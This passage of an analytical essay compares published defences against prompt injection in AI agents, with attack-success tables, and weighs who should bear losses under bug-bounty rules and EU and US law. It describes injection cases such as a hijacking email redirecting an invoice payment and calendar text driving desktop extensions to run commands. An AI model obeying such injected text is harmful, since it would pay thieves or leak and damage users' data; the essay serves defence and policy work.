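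The open-action figures rest on only four user requests in AgentDojo, which produce 24 cases, so the 21% represents five successes. In AgentDyn, which has twelve such requests, the pattern held for coding and shopping tasks but not for everyday errands, where attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in more than 66% of cases in every group. Ma and colleagues think the agent read much the same material whatever the user had asked. Precise wording probably helps most when it also reduces what the agent has to read.

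### Outside tests of system-level defences

System-level defences have faced far fewer adaptive tests than filters have. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, researchers at LaunchSafe, a security company, tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, a fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, while an attack aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time.

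The result modestly supports Progent. LaunchSafe tried only one adaptive template, and the researchers suspect that the disguise meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the text less effective on the agent. They call the results preliminary. The three runs used the same tasks and settings, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable on those tasks but is little evidence about other tasks. No attack succeeded in the office work group, one of the three groups of tasks, even without a defence. Excluding that group, the average attack success rate was 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent under the fixed attack and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive one.

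With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. LaunchSafe builds its own products on this kind of defence, so it had some reason to hope that Progent would withstand the attacks.

Aljumaily and colleagues compared policy checks, human approval and provenance tracking, which records whether the agent has read untrusted text. Their runs with real models used only fixed attacks. On the larger of the two models, text defences (spotlighting combined with a detector) stopped every attack, while code that allowed only what the task required let 7.7% through. All the attacks that got past the code came from one task, in which the model wrote something false in a report it had permission to write.

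Aljumaily and colleagues used a simulation to study attackers who keep trying. Within 25 attempts, the simulated attacks succeeded every time against the text defences and 8% of the time against the strictest code. The result for text defences is weak evidence, because the simulation assumes that they weaken with each attempt. The researchers also estimated the effect of ten attempts using rates they had measured in real models. By that estimate, the marking and detector together failed 38% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one. The measured rates came from fixed attacks, so this estimate doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector either.

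The most useful simulation assumes a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker. Training, marking and filtering gave no protection, and a severe action went through in every case. A simple list of permitted tools reduced that to 62% of cases, and careful checks on the tools' arguments reduced it to 8%. Permissions tied to the particular task reduced it to zero, leaving only lesser harm.

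When the provenance tracking that triggers human approval stopped working altogether, the average harm rose only to 0.69 on a scale of 10, the same as with the code alone. Gaps in the policy did more damage, and human approval could not make up for them. The average harm was 1.62 when each rule had a one in five chance of being missing, and 3.21 when the chance was two in five. The zero for severe actions is also partly built in, because the code's permissions matched the list of authorised actions that the researchers used to score the results, whereas a firm has to write its own list.

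Labels that track where data came from can have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives examples from CaMeL in which one value influences another without passing on its label, and warns that the guarantee covers only the influences that the labels track. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways information could leak past its labels. Engineers can repair such faults once they find them, but few people outside the teams that build these systems have looked. The low attack rates in AutoDojo come from attackers who rewrote a hostile text, which is quite different from searching for faults in the surrounding code.

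### The results side by side

The table gives attack success rates in per cent and utility lost in percentage points. The rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 come from Nasr and colleagues, the rows for GPT-4o-mini from Ma and colleagues, the second Progent row from LaunchSafe, and the last two rows from Aljumaily and colleagues.

| Defence | Location | Model tested | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Utility lost | Who can install it |
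|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | Model | Llama 3.3 (70B), retrained | 5 | 96 | None | Model maker, or a developer who runs an open model |
| Spotlighting | Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 99 | None | Developer |
| PIGuard | Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 71 | 35 | Developer or platform |
| MELON | Text and tool calls | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 89 | 16 | Developer |
| Spotlighting | Text | GPT-4o-mini | 51.7 | 46.8 | 7 | Developer |
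| PIGuard | Text | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 28.0 | 23 | Developer or platform |
| Progent | System | GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 7.7 | 4 | Developer |
| DRIFT | System | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 6.4 | 18 | Developer |
| ROPE | System | GPT-4o-mini | 6.4 | 4.4 | 7 | Developer |
| CaMeL | System | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 40 | Developer who rebuilds the agent |
| Progent | System | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 2.6 | 18, under attack | Developer |
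| Permissions tied to the task | System | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 8, simulated | None | Developer |
| Approval prompts alone | User | Simulated | 18 | 64 | 1 | Developer or platform |

The six GPT-4o-mini rows are the fairest comparison because they share a model, a set of cases and a limit on attempts, though the practice versions of Progent and DRIFT make their adaptive figures somewhat too low. The three Gemini rows can be compared with one another but not with the GPT-4o-mini rows, where the attacker had far fewer attempts. Spotlighting's 99% on Gemini and 46.8% on GPT-4o-mini are therefore not evidence that GPT-4o-mini is safer. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded almost twice as often against GPT-4o-mini as against Gemini.

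Meta SecAlign is a separate model, so its row reflects both its training and its other differences from Gemini. Its fixed result is 5% because Nasr and colleagues reran the test; the earlier published figure was 2%. LaunchSafe measured utility during attacks, while the other rows show utility without attacks. The approval row assumes an unusually attentive reviewer, so its result is only an optimistic estimate.

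### Combining defences

Developers can combine these defences, and *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested some combinations. One combination of four reduced attack success to 0.0%, but the agent completed only 5.0% of ordinary tasks. With a combination of two, 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 77.5% of tasks and used fewer tokens than an agent with no defence.

The types of defence in a combination mattered more than the number. Thirteen pairs that only changed or filtered text let through 7.1% of attacks on average, while thirteen mixed pairs, which combined a text defence with a limit or check on actions, let through 1.7%. Mixed pairs can still block a harmful tool call after the text defence has missed the message that caused it. Both kinds of pair completed fewer tasks than the better of their two defences did alone, by 19.8% for the text-only pairs and 16.0% for the mixed pairs.

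## Who should carry the responsibility

Pairing a text defence with a limit on actions often requires more than one organisation. For the invoice assistant, the model maker trains the model, the developer writes the check on payments, and the firm keeps the ledger that the check relies on. If the stranger still gets paid, each can point to something another should have done.

People who disagree about who is responsible may also be answering different questions: who could have prevented the payment, who had a duty to prevent it, and who bears the loss. A developer may have been able to add a check easily even though no law or contract required it. The firm may lose the money even though it had no way to examine the model.

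### Who could have stopped the payment

The table covers ability first, for the case where the stranger's message led the assistant to pay the wrong account for the print shop's invoice.

| Party | What it could have done | What it didn't know | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to ignore instructions in email | Who the firm's suppliers are | High, but spread over every application that uses the model |
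| Developer | Check the account against the ledger, outside the model | Whether a supplier missing from the ledger is genuine | Moderate, and paid once for all customers |
| Platform | Restrict risky actions, or notice the same message in many mailboxes | Which payments this firm intended | Moderate, and shared |
| Deployer | Cap payments, or leave the bank account unconnected | How the model and the application work inside | Low for a cap, higher if staff go back to paying by hand |
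| User | Phone the supplier before a first payment | That a message had misled the assistant | A few minutes each time |

The print shop is an established supplier, so the developer's check would have been enough. If that check costs $500,000 a year to build and maintain and the developer has 10,000 customers, it costs $50 a year per firm, far less than any of them would pay to have its own version written. A new supplier has no ledger entry to compare against. A bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour can make a five-minute phone call for $2.50, and the developer can't easily buy the same assurance for that price. These figures are invented, but they show why the party that can protect one payment most cheaply may be the wrong one to protect the next.

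### The case for makers and platforms

In 2023 CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. The agencies wanted products to be secure when they arrive, without extra charges or a long list of settings to change. They suggested replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to lock a product down, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of opening up a product that arrives locked. By that standard, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode has the wrong default, since the user has to switch it on.

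An older economic argument supports the same position. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to compare the two costs and take any precaution worth taking. A supplier that had to repay misdirected payments would probably build the $50 check quite soon. If it found no affordable check that worked, it might withdraw the payment feature, and on Calabresi's reasoning that could be the right result.

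The security engineer Ross Anderson applied this kind of reasoning to computers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). His best-known example is disputes over cash machines. If a customer in the US denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud, while US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The comparison is historical and the countries differed in other ways, but it fits the suspicion that a supplier protects its customers better when it pays for their losses.

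Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's point that people will pay for software that protects their own computer but have little reason to pay to stop that computer from being used against someone else. An assistant that forwards a malicious email to a firm's contacts harms other firms, so its owner has too little reason to prevent this. A supplier liable for the harm to all of those firms would have more reason to prevent it.

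The argument is weaker where the supplier of a system lacks the necessary information or control. The bank in Anderson's example ran the machines and kept the records. An assistant's developer doesn't choose how much the firm lets the assistant pay, and may not know that the firm's bookkeeper intends to use a new supplier. If the developer must repay every loss, customers also have less reason to set a cap or make the phone call. And a small developer may not have the money to repay the victim, whatever the rule.

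### The case for deployers

David C puts more of the work on the organisations that build and use these systems. He wants security teams and risk owners to manage the remaining risk in how they design, build and operate the system, or to reconsider using a language model. He also advises buyers to be wary of anyone who offers to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

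One large advantage of making the deployer responsible is that the deployer, rather than the model maker or the developer, decides what is at stake. An assistant that poses a minor risk when a firm uses it to sort mail poses a serious one when a firm connects it to a bank account.

Government agencies give similar advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 1, 2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends considering other ways to handle a repetitive task, including dropping it. A firm that pays the print shop the same amount every month could set up a standing order instead of using the assistant.

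One of their scenarios resembles the invoice case. An organisation gives an agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts to handle purchasing, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses. With the agent's permissions, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The tool's supplier makes the attack possible, but the permissions the organisation chose determine how much damage it does.

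Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks would rule out most payments by an agent, and many firms will ignore it. Banks have to take such warnings more seriously, and they seem to be settling on a compromise. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, Constantin (2026) interviewed Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling agents. He said that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection, and that in his customers' deployments agents recommend and people approve anything significant. A supplier has an obvious interest in leaving accountability with its customers. But the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has warned that companies building AI agents may themselves need its authorisation, so banks may not be the only ones held accountable.

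A bank can employ people to test an agent and write its rules, but the bookkeeper's firm can't. Even a large organisation can't find and repair a fault inside a hosted product, as EchoLeak showed. Deployers' responsibility is therefore easiest to justify for the choices they make themselves, such as which accounts to connect and how much the assistant may spend.

David C's own history of SQL injection lends some support to the other side. By his account, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches. Those defaults came largely from suppliers of software tools, and they protected many website owners who had never heard of SQL injection. He fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks if developers ignore the problem.

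### Dividing the duties

Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" models, which divide security work between supplier and customer. If a firm rents a server, the cloud company secures the building and the hardware, while the firm decides who may log in. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. A customer that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the first two layers to Microsoft, while one that builds its own takes on more of them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts projects into five kinds, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and the customer's duties grow from the first kind to the last.

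TS 104 223, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, assigns security requirements to named roles. Developers create or adapt the model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the data it uses. The specification also recognises end-users and affected people who never use the system. David C arranged his advice to match the specification. A drawback for the question here is that "developer" covers both the company that trains a model and the one that builds an email assistant with it, although they control very different things.

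The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners divide the work by stage. Their guidance on design is mainly for developers, the guidance on building and testing agents is for developers and vendors, and the guidance on deployment and daily operation is for vendors and operators. Their advice to developers and vendors includes allowing only approved outside tools and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. Operators should monitor what an agent does internally as well as its inputs and outputs.

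These divisions are useful for finding work that nobody has done. They are less useful for assigning blame, because an injection passes through several layers before it causes harm, and every party may have done its part reasonably well. The agencies describe a related difficulty. When several agents work together to approve a payment, it becomes hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. The agencies recommend a single log of all exchanges between agents and advise organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. A firm's internal policy can't bind its suppliers, though, so the firm would also need a contract with them.

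A contract could assign each loss to the party responsible for the control that failed. If the product let the assistant pay an account that contradicted the ledger, the developer would bear the loss. If the firm had switched off the ledger check, the firm would bear it. The firm would also bear it if the assistant clearly warned that the account was new and the bookkeeper approved the payment without a call, since the firm employs her and sets her procedures. The model maker would be answerable for its own promises, for instance if it advertised an attack success rate that its tests did not support. This scheme depends on a log that shows which control failed. It also depends on the developer having supplied the control, because a contract that held developers liable only for failed controls would reward them for offering none.

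### The user's choice and consent

The best argument for holding users responsible is that they are free to take risks with what belongs to them. A person may reasonably connect her own email and bank account to an assistant because the time saved is worth more to her than a small chance of loss. She knows which payments she wants, and a supplier that had to guard against every mistake might refuse to let her connect the accounts. Someone who installs a program from the internet normally accepts some risk too.

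A user needs some understanding of a risk to consent to it. If she is warned only that prompt injection is possible, she still doesn't know how often it succeeds on this product or what the assistant could do with the accounts she connects. The earlier evidence on approval prompts also gives little reason to think that clicking "allow" reflects a considered decision. It would help her more to know the largest payment the assistant can make without asking, and whether the supplier will refund a payment she didn't request.

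The bookkeeper may not have made the choice. Her employer installed the assistant, and the money belongs to the firm. If the assistant leaks the firm's correspondence, the loss may also fall on customers and job applicants who didn't know an agent was reading their messages. The user's consent can't justify passing that risk to them.

### What suppliers count as a vulnerability

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security faults. The rules show which faults a company accepts responsibility for fixing. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March, separate from its existing one for conventional vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of indirect injection, in which outside text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are excluded,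 although OpenAI runs private campaigns on some of them. OpenAI therefore treats indirect injection, at least when it is reliable, as a fault in its product rather than the victim's mistake.

The 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, since a model can respond differently each time. But it is a poor guide to which attacks matter. An injection that works one time in ten would miss the threshold, yet an attacker who sent it to 1,000 similar assistants would succeed about 100 times.

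Google also pays according to the harm. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced a bounty for AI after existing schemes had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products can earn $20,000, and one that steals sensitive data can earn $15,000. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives as qualifying examples an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Complaints about what a model writes go through the product's feedback button instead, because Kotsovinos and Flynn think fixing those problems requires long-term training of the whole model.

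In February 2026, a dispute arose over tools that users had installed themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that LayerX, a browser security company, had found a flaw affecting more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions for Anthropic's desktop assistant. The extensions ran with the user's full privileges and without a sandbox. If a user made a vague request for the assistant to deal with her calendar, hostile text in an event could lead it to run commands on her computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

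Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it fell outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. It described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose the extensions and grant the permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack required a user to have installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and recommended the same caution as with any third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI companies ask for deep access to sensitive data and then don't see themselves as responsible when something goes wrong. He called for a shared responsibility model that makes clear who secures each layer.

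Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is fair up to a point. A person who installs a program and gives it full access to her computer has made a real decision, and LayerX chose the severity score itself. But Anthropic distributed the extensions through its own marketplace with one-click installation, and its model determined how they were combined. A user who installs a calendar tool and, separately, a tool that runs commands may not imagine that an invitation could connect the two. Anthropic was much better placed to foresee this, and could have required confirmation before the assistant ran a command after reading outside text. Its position seems reasonable for programmers who wanted an unrestricted tool, but harder to defend for everyone else who could install the extensions.

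Anthropic accepts responsibility more readily for extensions it wrote itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* describes flaws that Koi Security found in three official extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Koi reported the flaws through Anthropic's bounty scheme, which verified them as high severity, with a score of 8.9.

### Product liability in the European Union

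Liability law, rather than a bounty rule, determines who compensates a victim. In the EU, much of the discussion concerns *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, however the customer gets it, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

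It would still not help the bookkeeper's firm. Only natural persons can claim, not companies, and a purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. The table applies these limits to several things a hijacked assistant might do.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A firm pays a thief | No | The victim is a company, and the loss is purely financial |
| A person's own assistant pays a thief | No | The loss is purely financial |
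| Private messages leak | Not by the leak alone | Data protection law may provide compensation |
| An agent destroys family photographs that had no backup | Yes, if the destruction causes a loss | The directive covers data not used for professional purposes |
| An agent deletes a firm's customer records | No | The data have a professional use |
| A hijacked device injures someone | Yes | The directive covers personal injury |

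Payments and leaks are the harms people discuss most in connection with prompt injection, and the directive largely leaves both to other law. For the harms it does cover, several of its rules favour the victim. An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product had a vulnerability that made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing the dangers in a warning or by excluding it in a contract. A notice that users remain responsible for everything an agent does would therefore not block a claim for destroyed photographs. But the victim's own negligence, such as failing to install a security update, can reduce or remove the compensation.

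The difficult issue is what counts as defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, given how it is presented and how people will foreseeably use it. A supplier might argue that nobody can expect an agent to resist every injection when the whole industry admits that none does. A claimant could answer that she expected the product to ask before permanently deleting anything, which is possible however easily the model is fooled. The claimant's argument seems stronger, especially as the directive counts foreseeable lapses of concentration as part of normal use. No court has yet ruled on a product under these rules, which did not apply before December 9.

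A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence will be hard to use for prompt injection in general, since researchers have described it publicly since 2022. It might work for an entirely new kind of attack. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce. If an update changes the product substantially, the product counts as new from that moment, which may bring some older assistants under the new rules.

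Under the European Union's directive, the maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product are both liable for damage the component causes, and the victim can claim the whole sum from either. A language model inside an email assistant would probably count as a component, so the model maker could share liability with the assistant's developer. The maker of the finished product can agree not to reclaim the money from a very small software supplier, but this doesn't affect the victim's claim.

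Responsibility for tools from outside suppliers depends on the manufacturer's consent. A manufacturer is responsible for such a tool if it authorises the connection or presents the tool as part of its product, but not just because its product can connect to the tool, or because it recommended a brand or failed to forbid the tool. A marketplace such as Anthropic's lies between these cases. Suppliers who give away free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

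Proving a defect in a language model could be expensive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a victim can ask a court for access to the manufacturer's relevant evidence. If the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity, the court should presume it, provided that the claimant shows it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. A record of tool calls would help either side.

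### European duties to prevent attacks

Two other EU laws set duties in advance instead of compensating victims. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected hardware and software to design them securely and to handle vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. As adopted in 2024, it required them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026, and to meet most other duties from December 11, 2027. It covers a desktop assistant or a browser, but generally not a service that runs only on the supplier's servers, unless that service forms part of such a product. According to Prighter's *Recital 31*, a copy of a passage in the Act, a manufacturer that fails to provide a security update may be liable for the resulting damage, whether or not it was at fault.

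Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and where appropriate they need measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording seems broad enough to cover it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's system approves it. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the article should apply to many such systems. It probably won't apply to an assistant that only answers email and pays invoices.

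Even suppliers of recruitment systems have more time to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The National Law Review reports that the duties for employment, credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery now start on August 2, 2028. Courts cannot enforce Article 15 against suppliers of these systems until the relevant date.

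Under the same amendment, suppliers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but only to take measures to support that understanding. Training has achieved little against phishing, so this change is unlikely to have much effect on the number of misdirected payments.

### The position in the United States

The US has no close equivalent to the EU directive. State law mostly governs liability for defective products, and in many states the economic loss rule prevents a buyer from using negligence or product liability to recover money lost through a disappointing product. The buyer then has to rely on the contract, in which software suppliers usually limit their liability.

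The joint guidance on agents creates no right to compensation either. It may still matter in court, since a negligence claim depends on whether somebody took reasonable care. A firm that gave an agent unlimited access to its bank account would have to explain why it ignored its own government's advice. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a note from a US law firm, tells organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced the risk.

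There seems to be no US ruling on who bears the loss when injected text hijacks an agent, but a 2024 Canadian decision gives some idea of how a court might treat a deployer. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misinformed about a fare by the chatbot on its website. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved no attacker, and the passenger was an outsider who had relied on the company. The tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

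For a misdirected payment, older banking law may matter more than anything written about AI. Under the rules US states have adopted for business transfers, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a payment that passes it. The bookkeeper's assistant uses the firm's real login, so its payment to the stranger would probably pass. The firm could then recover the money from the thief, if he is found, or from the developer, if the contract allows it, though a firm of that size rarely gets to negotiate the contract.
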